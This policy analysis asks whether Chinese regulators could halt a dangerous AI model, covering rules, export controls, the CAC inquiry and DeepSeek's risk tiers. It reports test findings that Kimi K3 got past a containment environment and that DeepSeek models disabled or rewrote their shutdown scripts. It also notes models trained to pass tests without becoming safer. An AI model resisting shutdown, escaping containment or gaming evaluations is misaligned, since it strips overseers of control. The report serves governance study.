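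The final rules took effect on 15 July 2026. On 4 July, Alibaba and ByteDance told users of Qianwen and Doubao that the features for building and chatting with custom characters would shut down on 15 July, according to Caixin's *Alibaba, ByteDance Pull Persona Chatbots as China Tightens AI Rules* (2026). Neither company answered Caixin's questions about the decision. They may have received a private instruction, or they may have decided that the features weren't worth the cost of complying.

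Either way, two of China's largest AI developers gave up a feature of their main chatbots by a fixed date, with no public order against them. A clear rule with a deadline seems to have been enough. This is encouraging for people who want a frontier test in the filing process, since Alibaba might hold back a model that was certain to fail before any official had to stop it. But the companies lost only one feature, and their assistants kept running. Giving up a new flagship model would be a much bigger loss, so a developer would have more reason to argue or look for a loophole.

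The rules didn't end the business altogether. The CAC's list for September and October includes one human-like service among the 133 new filings. A company could therefore legally bring such a product back if it satisfied the CAC.

### The inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot

In September 2026 the CAC reportedly opened an inquiry into two of the developers most relevant to this report. The inquiry was prompted by a report that Anthropic, an American competitor, published on 10 September. It alleged that seven Chinese companies had been sending requests to Anthropic's Claude models through fraudulent accounts and using the answers to improve their own models, a practice known as distillation. Some of these requests came from the companies' own customers, who believed they were talking to a Chinese chatbot.

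Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, puts the total at roughly 190 million exchanges. Alibaba accounted for more than 151 million and Moonshot for about 23 million. DeepSeek accounted for 12.1 million, all within 14 days in July.

On 22 September the news site The Information reported the inquiry in *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*, citing people with knowledge of it. The CAC had summoned all seven companies but soon concentrated on DeepSeek and Moonshot. According to the Russian state outlet Sputnik, which relayed the story, officials visited both companies' offices and interviewed executives and staff. The officials feared that sensitive military, police and business data had reached an American company. Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot commented publicly, and the CAC has not confirmed the inquiry, so the evidence for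 it comes mainly from one news site's anonymous sources.

Alibaba sent by far the most requests, but the CAC focused on DeepSeek and Moonshot. A reporter on the story said it chose them because of the specific examples in Anthropic's report. The choice fits the inquiry's apparent purpose of addressing leaked police data, which benefits no one in Beijing. Officials who wanted to stop distillation would have started with Alibaba, but they had less reason to stop it because it helps Chinese companies catch up.

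If the report is accurate, CAC officials went to DeepSeek's offices in less than two weeks, despite its favoured status. They acted on a technical report from a company that Chinese newspapers were attacking that same month. So a foreign source doesn't automatically discredit a finding, at least when the finding is about Chinese secrets leaving the country.

The inquiry doesn't seem to have slowed either company. As of 22 September the CAC had not decided on a penalty, and no outcome has become public since. Moonshot released a new flagship model on 23 October. DeepSeek received an official clearance at about the same time, and reportedly raised $15 billion from the technology company Tencent and the battery maker CATL. A fine could still follow, since the CAC took more than a year to publish its findings on Didi.

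In May 2025 a national cybersecurity centre listed 35 apps that had illegally collected personal information, including Moonshot's Kimi and Zhipu's Qingyan, according to the OECD's *35 AI Chat Apps, Including Zhipu Qingyan and Kimi* (2025). Both companies remained among China's leading developers.

### Export controls and two quick registrations

On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of controlled exports, 23 of them in AI. Companies may not export technologies the catalogue lists as banned, and need a licence to export those it lists as restricted. The commerce ministry's spokesperson cited national security and said the controls should keep AI under human control and prevent technology from escaping control or spreading improperly. Of all the actions in the table, this one has the official justification closest to frontier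 risk.

Some of the entries fit that justification. The ministries would ban the export of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict the export of technology that uses AI to find software vulnerabilities. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists others that have more to do with secrets and industrial advantage, such as models trained on sensitive national data, agents built for defence or government, and designs for advanced AI chips.

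The draft also sets numerical thresholds for large models, which TC260 left out of its first framework. According to *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026), a model would come under control if it used more than 10²⁶ operations of training compute, had more than 2 trillion parameters, or ranked in the global top ten for capability.

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how differently these tests can come out. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 104 billion of them active at a time, according to 凤凰网科技's *月之暗面开源Kimi K3.1 Pro，登顶Agent Arena开源模型榜* (2026).

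1. Size: 2.8 trillion is more than 2 trillion, so the model is covered.
2. Compute: a common rule of thumb multiplies active parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six. To reach 10²⁶, Moonshot would have needed about 160 trillion tokens, more than four times what Alibaba reported for its Qwen3 models in 2025. The model's basic training therefore probably stayed below the limit.
3. Rank: the model came 13th on Agent Arena, a leaderboard for AI agents, but fourth in the world on another ranking. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) notes that the ministries haven't identified which rankings count.

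None of the three thresholds measures danger directly. A small model specialised in designing pathogens could fall below all of them, and a huge but harmless model would still be covered.

The draft matters most for open weights. The Interim Measures don't clearly apply to a model that a developer only publishes for download, but officials can treat publication as a transfer of technology abroad. Since 16 October, exporters of the listed technologies have had to register with the commerce ministry before exporting, even though the catalogue isn't final, so a Chinese developer now faces a registration procedure before releasing its weights worldwide.

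The procedure is light, though. Companies decide for themselves whether their technology is covered. The ministry plans to license open-source releases automatically, so a company can in effect export as soon as it has reported. The controls do not cover technology that is already public, or selling access to a model through an app or programming interface. The ministry says it consulted the main companies beforehand and that the great majority of AI technology will remain free to export.

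DeepSeek and MiniMax completed the registration in less than a week. On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, announced that both had done so and could publish and license their models abroad. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026), a Reuters report, describes this as state approval and adds that neither company immediately replied to questions. "Approval" may be too strong a word, because the ministry introduced the registration mainly to learn what companies want to export and to guard against possible risks, and there is no public sign that anyone tested the models. The quick announcement was probably meant to reassure investors and foreign customers that the new controls would not stop China's best-known developers.

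The CAC was reportedly investigating DeepSeek at the time. Either the commerce ministry didn't consider the inquiry a reason to wait, or the CAC had no objection. If one agency can clear a company while another is investigating it, an evaluator that warns one agency can't assume the other will delay its approval.

Public comments closed on 15 November, and no final catalogue had appeared by early December, so the temporary registration still applies. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on the American platform Hugging Face on 5 November (Beijing time). It is unclear whether Moonshot registered first.

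The ban on exporting malicious code could eventually give officials a stronger tool. If they decided that a model's hacking ability amounted to the banned technology, the developer couldn't get any export licence, even an automatic one. That would be a new and broad reading of the ban, and it would stop only exports, so the developer could keep training the model and offering it to customers in China.

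### Kimi K3 and its successor

In August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had got past a test environment meant to contain it. This is the closest case so far to a test of whether China would halt a model, because a government body had found a leading Chinese model doing something Chinese officials describe as a danger. If Moonshot kept to its planned release date of 27 July, the weights were already public by then, but officials could still have suspended Moonshot's own service or demanded to inspect its next model.

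No Chinese response to the finding has been publicly established. The Reuters report in The Straits Times mentioned the finding a month later, in an account of how Beijing is preparing for loss of control, and described no official reaction. This is weak evidence of inaction, since officials could have summoned Moonshot privately. The contrast with the data inquiry is still worrying. The warnings about leaked data and containment both concerned Moonshot and came from abroad within a few weeks of each other. Officials reportedly went to the company's offices in response to the data warning, but no reaction to the containment warning is publicly known.

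Moonshot did make its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, safer in one respect. The technology site 快科技 reported at the release that Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The older Kimi K3 had scored 33 percent, so the removal took away about a sixth of the improvement, and K3.1 Pro was still far better at hacking than K3.

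Moonshot deserves credit for giving up some performance in a very competitive market. But if a regulator had set a fixed limit of 50 percent, Kimi K3 would have passed and Kimi K3.1 Pro would have failed, with or without the cyberattack material. Instead, Moonshot was free to decide that 81 was acceptable, and it published the weights less than two weeks after the release.

The state may have influenced the decision. The export draft, which included a ban on malicious code technology, appeared a week before the new model. The commerce ministry had consulted major companies before publishing it, so Moonshot could have known about the ban in advance. There is no direct evidence of this, and a developer that sells to foreign businesses has good commercial reasons to avoid a reputation for helping hackers.

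### What secrecy could hide

A secret halt over frontier risk is possible. Regulators can refuse a filing, phone a company or summon it to a talk without leaving any public trace. The Ministry of State Security has even less reason to announce its actions. If officials had made DeepSeek abandon an unreleased model, outsiders would have seen only a late release, which could always be explained another way. The press attributed one DeepSeek delay to trouble with Huawei's chips, and few people outside the company could have checked that explanation.

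Some halts would be much harder to hide. Hundreds of millions of people use Chinese chatbots, and they would notice within minutes if a popular one went offline. Leading developers also have investors, business customers and staff who talk. The Information learned of the CAC's inquiry within two weeks of Anthropic's report, and the Financial Times heard about a failed filing from an ordinary employee. A ban of several months on a flagship model would probably have leaked too. The halts most likely to have stayed secret are therefore short delays and those early in a model's development.

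The lack of a public case is also weaker evidence that regulators are unwilling to act than it might seem. Regulators can refuse to act on a finding only if somebody brings them one, and no Chinese tester is publicly known to have reported a severe frontier risk in a favoured developer's model and asked for a halt. CAICT's two high-risk ratings came closest, but CAICT isn't known to have asked for a halt.

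## Whether party control makes a halt easier or harder

Chinese testers have already published worrying results about DeepSeek. In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group with core members from Tsinghua University, ran 34 tests on the company's V4.1 Flash model. When warned of imminent shutdown, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of tests, according to *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. When the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2 percent. A month later Concordia AI found that a larger DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, sometimes tried to rewrite its own shutdown script. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) gives the rate as 40 percent without the company's filters and 12 percent with them.

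Both groups also found the newer versions safer than earlier ones, and neither set of results would justify a halt. If the results had been far worse, the party's control over companies might have made it either easy to stop DeepSeek, because the company could not have resisted, or hard, because no regulator would have dared to act before the leaders agreed.

### The argument that a halt is easier

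1. China's leaders can order any company in the country to stop.
2. Courts, shareholders and lobbyists can't block such an order for long.
3. Filings, state shareholdings and party committees inside companies give officials ready ways to enforce it.
4. The party prizes control, so it has its own reason to fear AI systems that escape control.
5. China could therefore halt a dangerous model more easily than a country where the developer can fight back.

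China's leaders have shown that they can destroy whole industries. In 2021 they banned companies from making a profit by tutoring children in school subjects, which the Carnegie Endowment cites as an example of the government wrecking an industry worth tens of billions of dollars with little hesitation. People in China often evade orders from Beijing, as officials in Hebei did when they hid their factories' emissions, but one AI developer is much easier to watch than a province full of factories. DeepSeek has a single management and few places where it could train a leading model, and officials in Zhejiang already closely watch its staff.

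Companies also have little chance of stopping an order in court. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor who wrote *High Wire*, a book on Chinese technology regulation, told Hendrix (2024), in *How China Regulates Tech*, that Western agencies meet much stronger resistance because judges review their decisions strictly. Chinese agencies can also do a company great harm without formally penalising it. When the antitrust regulator announced its investigation of Alibaba in a single sentence on Christmas Eve 2020, the company's shares fell by more than 13 percent on the next trading day, a loss of over $100 billion in market value. Angela Zhang believes the regulator chose this form of announcement deliberately, since it had never announced an investigation that way before.

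Investors and companies still have some influence. Alibaba lost about three-quarters of its market value during the technology crackdown, investors fled, and after about 18 months the government signalled clearly that it would ease the pressure. Companies can also help shape rules before they take effect. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* describes closed-door talks in the summer of 2026 between officials and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. The options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The draft that followed in October was close to the light end, with automatic licences for open-source releases. The companies may have contributed to that outcome, although the ministries had their own reasons to want Chinese models used abroad. But such influence takes months, so it threatens a long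 halt much more than a sudden one.

The levers are better suited to stopping a company than to finding out what it has built. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) finds no sign that Chinese testers work as closely with the country's AI developers as CAISI's testers do with American ones. A party committee inside a company could partly make up for this. Its secretary might not understand a test for self-replication, but would probably notice if several senior engineers were frightened. However, the secretary may also be a manager whose bonus depends on the launch, which would be a reason not to report the engineers' fears.

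The premise that the party fears AI is the most doubtful. The party has long feared information that spreads, but the Carnegie Endowment suggests that officials may have relaxed about chatbots because a forbidden answer reaches one user at a time, while a forbidden social media post can reach millions. The CAC approved 64 services in 2023 and 238 in 2024. However, officials have started to voice a different worry, that a model could resist shutdown. In September 2026 Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged both loss of control and the use of AI in biology as risks. The party therefore has a motive to halt some models, but the motive is new, and nobody has yet seen it outweigh the wish for growth.

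### The argument that a halt is harder

1. An evaluator has no protection from the officials who set growth goals.
2. Officials pay for stopping a national success, and are seldom blamed for a risk that has not yet caused harm.
3. Subordinates soften bad news as they pass it up.
4. Ministries and local governments defend their companies.
5. A halt would look like yielding to the United States.
6. An evaluator's finding is therefore unlikely to stop a favoured developer.

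#### Regulators without independence

Margaret Pearson, an American political scientist, studied the regulators China created around the turn of the century for industries such as electricity, telecoms and insurance. In articles from the mid-2000s, she argued that they looked like independent Western regulators but did not work like them. The party appointed the heads of both the regulators and the big state companies they supervised, and older planning bodies kept the most important decisions. For example, the electricity regulator was founded in 2003, but the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) kept control over electricity prices and the approval of large power projects. Ten years later, the government merged the regulator into an energy agency under the NDRC.

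An AI evaluator would start from a weaker position than that regulator, which had the rank of a ministry. But testers in the United States also face political pressure. According to Asia Society, the White House pushed out the new head of CAISI in April 2026, four days into the job, over past work for Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports on models. Neither country could halt a developer if doing so required an independent evaluator.

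American newspapers reported both events and Congress could ask about them, whereas a Chinese official could remove the head of CAICT's testing team without anyone outside the industry ministry knowing why. Pearson's argument therefore still holds, though China's nuclear safety regulator shows that a body can do serious technical work without independence if it has inspectors, clear rules and the right to withhold a licence. AI testers so far have few inspectors, no clear rules and no right to withhold a licence.

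#### What an official stands to lose

A small calculation shows why a sensible official might let a dangerous model through. Call the chance that the model causes a disaster *p*, and the chance that this particular official then gets the blame *q*. Call the damage that blame would do to the official's career *B*, and the damage from halting a national champion *C*. For the official's career, a halt is the safer choice only if:

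*p* × *q* × *B* > *C*

Suppose there is a 5 percent chance of a disaster such as an epidemic, and a 20 percent chance that an official would be blamed if it happened. The official then has a 1 percent chance of being blamed, so a halt is in the official's interest only if it would do them less than a hundredth of the harm that the blame would. The risk is terrible for the country, but an ambitious official could ignore it without being stupid or especially wicked.

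China does sometimes punish officials for inaction. In April 2003 the health minister and the mayor of Beijing lost their posts over the cover-up of SARS, a deadly lung disease, but only after people had died and the cover-up had become public. An official who approves an AI model may have moved to another province by the time anyone misuses it, and a dozen colleagues will have signed the same file.

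Testers can change this calculation by putting their warnings in writing. If a dated warning addressed to a named official raises that official's chance of being blamed for inaction from 20 to 80 percent, inaction becomes four times as risky for them. Written warnings may be the easiest protection for an evaluator to use, but officials then have a reason to discourage them.

#### Bad news on its way up

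Angela Zhang considers poor information one of the greatest weaknesses of an authoritarian system. Reports pass through many levels, each of which loses or distorts something, so problems are severe by the time the leaders understand them. Zhang's examples are the technology crackdown and China's COVID controls, which the government kept for nearly three years and then dropped almost overnight.

The start of the COVID-19 pandemic is a closer parallel to AI testing. After SARS, China built a system that let hospitals report unusual infections directly to national health officials, so that local leaders could not hide an outbreak. When a new coronavirus appeared in Wuhan in late 2019, local officials interfered and the system did not work as intended, according to press reports at the time. Police also reprimanded a doctor who had warned colleagues. Being able to report directly to Beijing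 was not enough, because hospital staff still had to answer to local superiors.

Yet bad news about DeepSeek reached the public in autumn 2026, so a leader who wanted to know about the risks could read about them in the newspaper. Fangcun AI took no money or special access from DeepSeek. Concordia AI did its test at DeepSeek's request, and *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company agreed not to review, change or block the findings. Tencent had two safety firms test its Hy4 model before release.

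This is real progress, but the findings were fairly mild, and the testers were not state employees who answer to a minister. China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media, warns readers not to treat China's many promises on AI safety, or Concordia AI's accounts of them, as a substitute for observable results. The sensible test is whether a state institute ever publishes equally unwelcome findings about a named company's unreleased model.

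#### Ministries, provinces and the right to say no

In *Policy Making in China* (1988), the American political scientists Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg studied energy decisions, including those on offshore oil and the Three Gorges Dam. They found that authority below the top leaders was so fragmented that no single body had enough of it to carry a large project through. Officials had to build agreement among ministries and provinces of equal rank at every stage, and when they failed, the decision went to higher officials or was delayed. Hubei province wanted the dam, but Sichuan stood to lose land under the reservoir. Sun Yat-sen had proposed a dam there in 1919, and the national legislature did not approve it until 1992.

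Their evidence comes from the 1980s, and Xi has since gathered far more power at the top. But centralisation has not removed the fragmentation underneath. Asia Society calls AI governance in China "fragmented by design", because Xi has divided the subject among several senior leaders instead of putting it under one chain of command. *High Wire* reports that departments inside China's antitrust regulator went on competing after the government created it in 2018 by merging the antitrust work of three agencies.

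Disagreement among ministries could help a tester hold back a chatbot, but it would make the release of model weights harder to stop. When many bodies can say no, whoever needs everyone's agreement is at a disadvantage, and the rules determine who that is. A company needs the CAC's approval to launch a chatbot, so doubts inside the CAC delay the launch, and the developer has to persuade officials to allow it. For published weights, export registration is almost automatic, so officials who want to intervene have to persuade one another.

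#### Yielding to America

The hostile reaction to Amodei's call for a slowdown suggests that a public halt would embarrass Beijing. Open models also bring China considerable benefits abroad. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* mentions goodwill, business for Chinese cloud companies and a challenge to expensive American models. A halt would give up some of these benefits while American developers carried on.

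On the other hand, Beijing could present a halt as the act of a responsible power, since it has been keen to be seen talking about AI safety. According to Asia Society, the Chinese government announced a dialogue on AI as a formal result of Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, while Washington had issued no matching statement by June. Fudan University's AI governance institute (2026) calls the long-term prospects for cooperation promising in a commentary on the visit.

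It might prefer to do that as part of a deal, since stopping a Chinese model for nothing in return is harder to justify at home. But this premise is the weakest of the five, because if the halt is quiet, nobody can see it as yielding.

### Too little, then too much

Angela Zhang's theory explains how both arguments can apply to China. She describes Chinese regulation as a pyramid with the leaders at the top, followed by the regulators, the companies and the public. Regulators answer to the leaders, so they do very little while the leaders support an industry. When the leaders signal a change, the regulators go too far, partly to prove their loyalty. The leaders take a long time to see the damage, and then policy swings back.

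In *High Wire*, Angela Zhang predicted that China's rules on AI would stay lax for quite some time, until something really bad happened. *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, an interview in The Strategist, describes the lax approach as a way to give Chinese companies an advantage over American and European ones. So far the prediction has held up for frontier risk but not for content, where the CAC has acted against thousands of products. Concordia AI's 2025 report on AI safety in China also fits the theory. It found that the CAC and the science ministry enforce their rules in campaigns, and called the results "selective and uneven".

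The robotaxi freeze suggests that a fairly minor incident may count as "something really bad". A hundred stalled cars, with no reported injuries, were enough to stop new permits nationwide. If the same is true of AI models, a frightening but harmless accident might do more for safety than years of test reports. The danger, according to Angela Zhang's theory, is that regulators would then overreact. They might block harmless models along with dangerous ones, investors would panic, and the leaders would lift the restrictions before anyone had written a good test.

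Scholars inside China are divided, and mostly cautious. Zhang Linghan, the law professor in Beijing, titled an analysis of the 2023 rules on generative AI with the party saying that failure to develop is the greatest threat to security. Others, cited by the Carnegie Endowment, borrow the language of the AI Plus programme to argue that the "addition" of new abilities needs a matching "subtraction" of unsafe practices and ungoverned experiments. Some scientists have gone further, joining the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in 2023 or signing a statement on the risk of extinction. In a study of China's AI safety association, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) credits such appearances with making safety a legitimate concern in China, though one that ranks below economic growth.

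Scholars' influence is hard to measure. Geopolitechs judges that many academic debates seem to have had little effect on policy. Scholars had their clearest success in 2023, when they helped soften the CAC's draft. But they were asking for looser rules at a time when the leaders wanted growth, so the episode is weak evidence of how officials would respond to a scholar who wanted DeepSeek stopped.

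### A red line two weeks before release

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a summary of its own policy for dangerous models, which covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, the company compares a new model with the best ones already available and puts it in one of three tiers.

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Before DeepSeek publishes the weights |
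|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but below the leading closed ones | Red-line analysis, protective measures, tests without filters, approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | The committee's approval and a documented safety margin below the red line |

Suppose that Shanghai AI Laboratory tests an unreleased DeepSeek model and finds that, without filters, it can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. This crosses one of the red lines that the laboratory wrote with Concordia AI, and DeepSeek's policy refers to the same set. DeepSeek plans to publish the weights in 14 days.

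#### Inside the company

At first, the laboratory would inform DeepSeek, whose project leader would have to report the new risk to the company's ethics committee. No published AI rule clearly obliges the laboratory or the project leader to tell the CAC.

DeepSeek's committee could stop the release in an afternoon. A model beyond a red line has no safety margin, and Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports that DeepSeek will not release a model if it judges the risks unacceptable. But the committee's members come from the company's own teams, including management, product and operations, and it invites outside experts only when it thinks they are necessary. The policy also relies on expert judgement and sets no fixed numerical limits. Members who wanted the launch could therefore argue that the novices in the laboratory's study had known too much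 biology, and ask for another study that would take a month.

They also have a respectable compromise. DeepSeek approves online services and published weights separately, so the committee could launch the model on the company's website, behind filters, and hold back the weights. If the filters were good, this would remove much of the risk from this particular danger. It would also set DeepSeek back less than a full halt, and other developers have started to release models in stages, as Zhipu did with GLM-5.3.

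#### Inside the state

If the committee approves the weights anyway, the laboratory has to take its finding to the government. It is well placed to do so because its director leads TC260's expert group, and another member could take the finding to the CAC within a day or two. The CAC sits under the party's cyberspace commission, whose members include Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff. Asia Society therefore expects threat assessments from the CAC to move quickly towards the top.

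By then others will have heard about it, and several have reasons to object:

- Zhejiang province would see a laboratory backed by Shanghai attacking its most famous company.
- The NDRC would ask what the delay would do to growth and to the spread of AI.
- The commerce ministry may already have registered the release for export, and would have to explain why.
- The foreign ministry benefits from open models. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* notes that 29 countries joined China's new AI cooperation organisation in July 2026, with its promise to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries.
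- DeepSeek would point out that the laboratory builds competing models.

These objectors have different patrons. According to Asia Society, Cai is involved in security, while two vice-premiers, Ding Xuexiang and Zhang Guoqing, oversee other areas: Ding economic planning and technology, and Zhang industry. A dispute between the CAC and the NDRC could therefore set Cai and Ding, two of Xi's most senior colleagues, against each other.

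The finding could stall in four places. The laboratory's managers might not want a fight with DeepSeek, the CAC might ask for a second test, the other ministries might refuse to agree, or the leaders might be busy. If each step has a 70 percent chance of succeeding in time, the chance that all four do is 0.7⁴, or about 24 percent. A confidential report straight to a senior leader is valuable because it skips the CAC and the other ministries, and leaving only two steps raises the chance to 49 percent. Nobody knows the real figures, and the steps are not independent, because a sufficiently frightening result would speed up all of them.

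If the release stops, it will most likely be because DeepSeek postpones it, perhaps after a call from an official who puts nothing in writing. A binding order within 14 days seems much less likely, and one that cites the red line as its reason seems even less likely.

#### If an incident has already occurred

If someone had used an older open model a week earlier to make a toxin that killed people in a Chinese city, the laboratory's finding would reach officials desperate to show that they were doing something. The NDRC and Zhejiang would keep quiet, because neither would want to be on record defending a model that might cause the next disaster. Within hours, the CAC could order DeepSeek to withhold the weights, and it would probably stop several other companies' models as well.

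The test result would matter less in this version than it seems to, because officials would be acting on the deaths and might well have stopped DeepSeek without any finding. The laboratory would be most useful afterwards, by showing which blocked models were safe to release.

#### If the company is less favoured

If the developer were a small start-up little known to its provincial government, rather than DeepSeek, the laws, the test and the danger would be the same, but almost all the objectors would disappear. Well within two weeks, a mid-level CAC official could phone the founder, mention the company's next filing and expect the weights to stay private.

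An evaluator could probably stop an obscure developer today. That would be of some use, since a small company can build a model specialised in biology. But testers tend to examine famous models, and the most capable general models mostly come from companies with powerful supporters.

#### If a foreign rival has just moved ahead

If an American company released a much stronger model the day before the laboratory reported, DeepSeek's supporters would say that China could not wait. The Carnegie Endowment's history suggests that China's leaders would be sympathetic, because they have tended to loosen control when they felt behind.

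DeepSeek's tiers depend on what other companies have released, so a model that had matched the best closed models in biology could drop from L3 to L2 without changing. DeepSeek would still have to do a red-line analysis, but the explicit requirement for a documented safety margin applies to L3. If Moonshot then published the weights of an even more capable model, DeepSeek's model could fall to L1 and need only the standard assessment.

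DeepSeek could defend this by saying that another dangerous model does little extra harm when a worse one is already free to download. That is often true of a single release. But if every developer reasons this way, each release lowers the standard for the next, and the first careless company sets it for everyone. A state evaluator with a fixed threshold would at least give the same answer whether or not a worse model was already available.

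### The halt leaders want and the halt only a tester wants

The premises about power and incentives can all be true, because the two arguments mostly concern different stages. China's leaders can stop any company once they decide to, which is the argument for an easier halt. The argument for a harder one is mostly about the period before that decision, when only a tester wants the model stopped and the leaders' subordinates may fail to tell them that they should stop it.

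The same arrangement makes the leaders' orders effective and makes officials reluctant to act without them. Nobody can refuse the leaders, so nobody below them wants to guess wrong about what they would like. Giving the party still more control over DeepSeek would make an order from Xi even more effective and a CAC official even less willing to act without one. China may therefore be better than the United States at halts ordered by its leaders and worse at halts that officials must start themselves, so it would be a mistake to rate it as about average at stopping AI companies.

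The real disagreement is over what the leaders would do once they knew what the evaluator had found. If the party fears uncontrollable systems as much as Xi's words about human control suggest, the problem is mainly getting the findings to the leaders, and an evaluator who does so will usually secure a halt. If the party puts growth and rivalry with America first, even a perfectly clear report could fail to bring about a halt. The thought experiment can't settle which priority would prevail, and no known case has tested it.

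Angela Zhang's account of Ant Group shows how regulators can win a leader's support for something they already want. In her account, the financial regulators were already determined to stop the share sale, and they reported the matter to the top leadership after Jack Ma's speech. The speech gave them a reason that a political leader would respond to immediately, which the loan figures had not. An AI tester could wait for a similar opportunity, but a developer with a release in 14 days may be too careful to provide one.

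A halt would be more reliable if the leaders decided on it in advance. They could announce that a model that fails a particular test must not be released, and that no official will suffer for enforcing this. China already has a harsher tool of the same kind, the one-vote veto (一票否决). Under it, a local official who fails on one priority, such as preventing unrest or deadly industrial accidents, can lose credit for everything else achieved that year. If the leaders applied it to AI, Zhejiang's officials would have as much reason to fear a dangerous DeepSeek model as they now have to protect the company, but they would also have a strong reason to keep laboratories from finding the danger.

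## Whether a halt would last and whether outsiders could confirm it

A halt takes one decision to start, but officials must keep defending it while the developer loses money and its rivals improve. As an invented example, suppose there is a 10 percent chance each month that officials give in to pressure or the developer finds a way round the order. The halt would then have about a 28 percent chance (0.9¹²) of lasting a year. If the monthly risk were 3 percent, the chance would be about 69 percent. A regulator who expects a fault to take a year to fix should therefore worry about even a small monthly risk.

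### Published weights

A regulator cannot recall an AI model once its files have been published. In November 2026 ifeng reported that people had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 600 million times and built over 170,000 other models from them. If a tester found a severe danger in one of these models, the CAC could shut down Alibaba's own service and order Chinese websites to delete the files, but copies abroad would keep working. Licence terms do little to control how those copies are used. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, note that Meta's licence prohibited military use, yet its models allegedly served Chinese military purposes. They add that users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they train it further.

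Published weights can also undermine a halt on an unpublished model. If the CAC blocked a new Qwen model whose predecessor was free to download, anyone with enough chips could train the predecessor further towards the same abilities.

The best remedy is to act before publication. For example, the state could make developers offer a new model online for three months before they publish its weights, so that testers and users can find problems while the company can still withdraw the model. The World Internet Conference report of November 2026 similarly recommends releasing open models in phases, depending on their abilities and the risk of misuse. China's new export registration already comes before publication, so officials could add a waiting period to it.

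### Work that moves elsewhere

Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can, after very little testing, freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release. Whether this would defeat a halt depends on what was wrong with the halted model. If DeepSeek's training methods had made its model resist shutdown, stopping DeepSeek might be enough, because Moonshot's next model might not have the same fault. But if the model was dangerous because it contained enough biological knowledge to guide a novice, any equally capable model would probably be dangerous too. Stopping DeepSeek would then delay the danger only until a rival caught up.

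A regulator could deal with this by banning all developers from releasing models above a certain score, instead of halting one company. But this would create more opponents than an order against DeepSeek, which would upset Zhejiang, because it would upset every province with a leading developer. It would also set the whole country back against the United States.

Engineers and chips can also move to other developers. If a halt left a DeepSeek team idle for six months, some of its members would probably leave and rebuild what they remembered elsewhere, without copying any files. A planner who supported the halt to free scarce chips might only be moving the dangerous work to another company.

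Developers can also rent computing power abroad, where Chinese inspectors have no authority. American policy may narrow this route, though for different reasons. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, mentions new American restrictions on advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres that Chinese customers can use.

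A state laboratory would be the most worrying place for a halted model to go. The CAC would see a model that can break into a power grid as a danger, but the army or an intelligence service might want to use it as a weapon. Officials could stop Alibaba from using the model and give a copy to a laboratory that no civilian tester can enter. No such case is known, though any would be secret.

The order could limit all this by covering the weights, the training code and the team as well as the product. The developer would have to seal the files, log every access and ask permission before transferring anything. The developer could also keep its engineers busy repairing the fault, which would give them less reason to leave. But the CAC cannot impose such terms on the army or the Ministry of State Security, so only the party's leaders could keep the work from moving there.

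### Orders that officials can quietly lift

An official with discretion to halt a release can do so with a phone call, because nobody has to prove much, and can lift the halt with another. The games regulator withdrew its draft rules within about a month, and the environment agency cleared most of the projects it had stopped in 2005 just as quickly.

When the regulator imposes a halt, it could also set the conditions for lifting it. The order would name the test the model must pass, the body that will run the test and the official who must approve lifting the halt, preferably one at least as senior as the official who imposed it. The developer would then know what the model had to achieve, and an official under pressure could point to a failed test instead of defending a personal judgement. The testers would have to keep the exact questions secret, or the developer could train the model to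 pass the test without making it any safer.

### What outsiders could see

The further back a halt reaches into a developer's work, the less of it outsiders can see.

| Halt | What outsiders would see | What could continue unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Filing refused | The model is missing from the CAC's list | Training and internal use |
| Service taken offline | The app stops answering | Training and internal use |
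| Weights withheld | No files on public websites | Private copies |
| Training or internal use stopped | Perhaps lower electricity use at a known data centre | The same work at another site |
| Research line closed | Fewer papers and job advertisements, after some months | The research itself |

Even the electricity meter would prove little, since the company could give the same chips other work.

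Foreign governments could therefore miss a real halt altogether, since Chinese testers publish few results and the authorities control the press.

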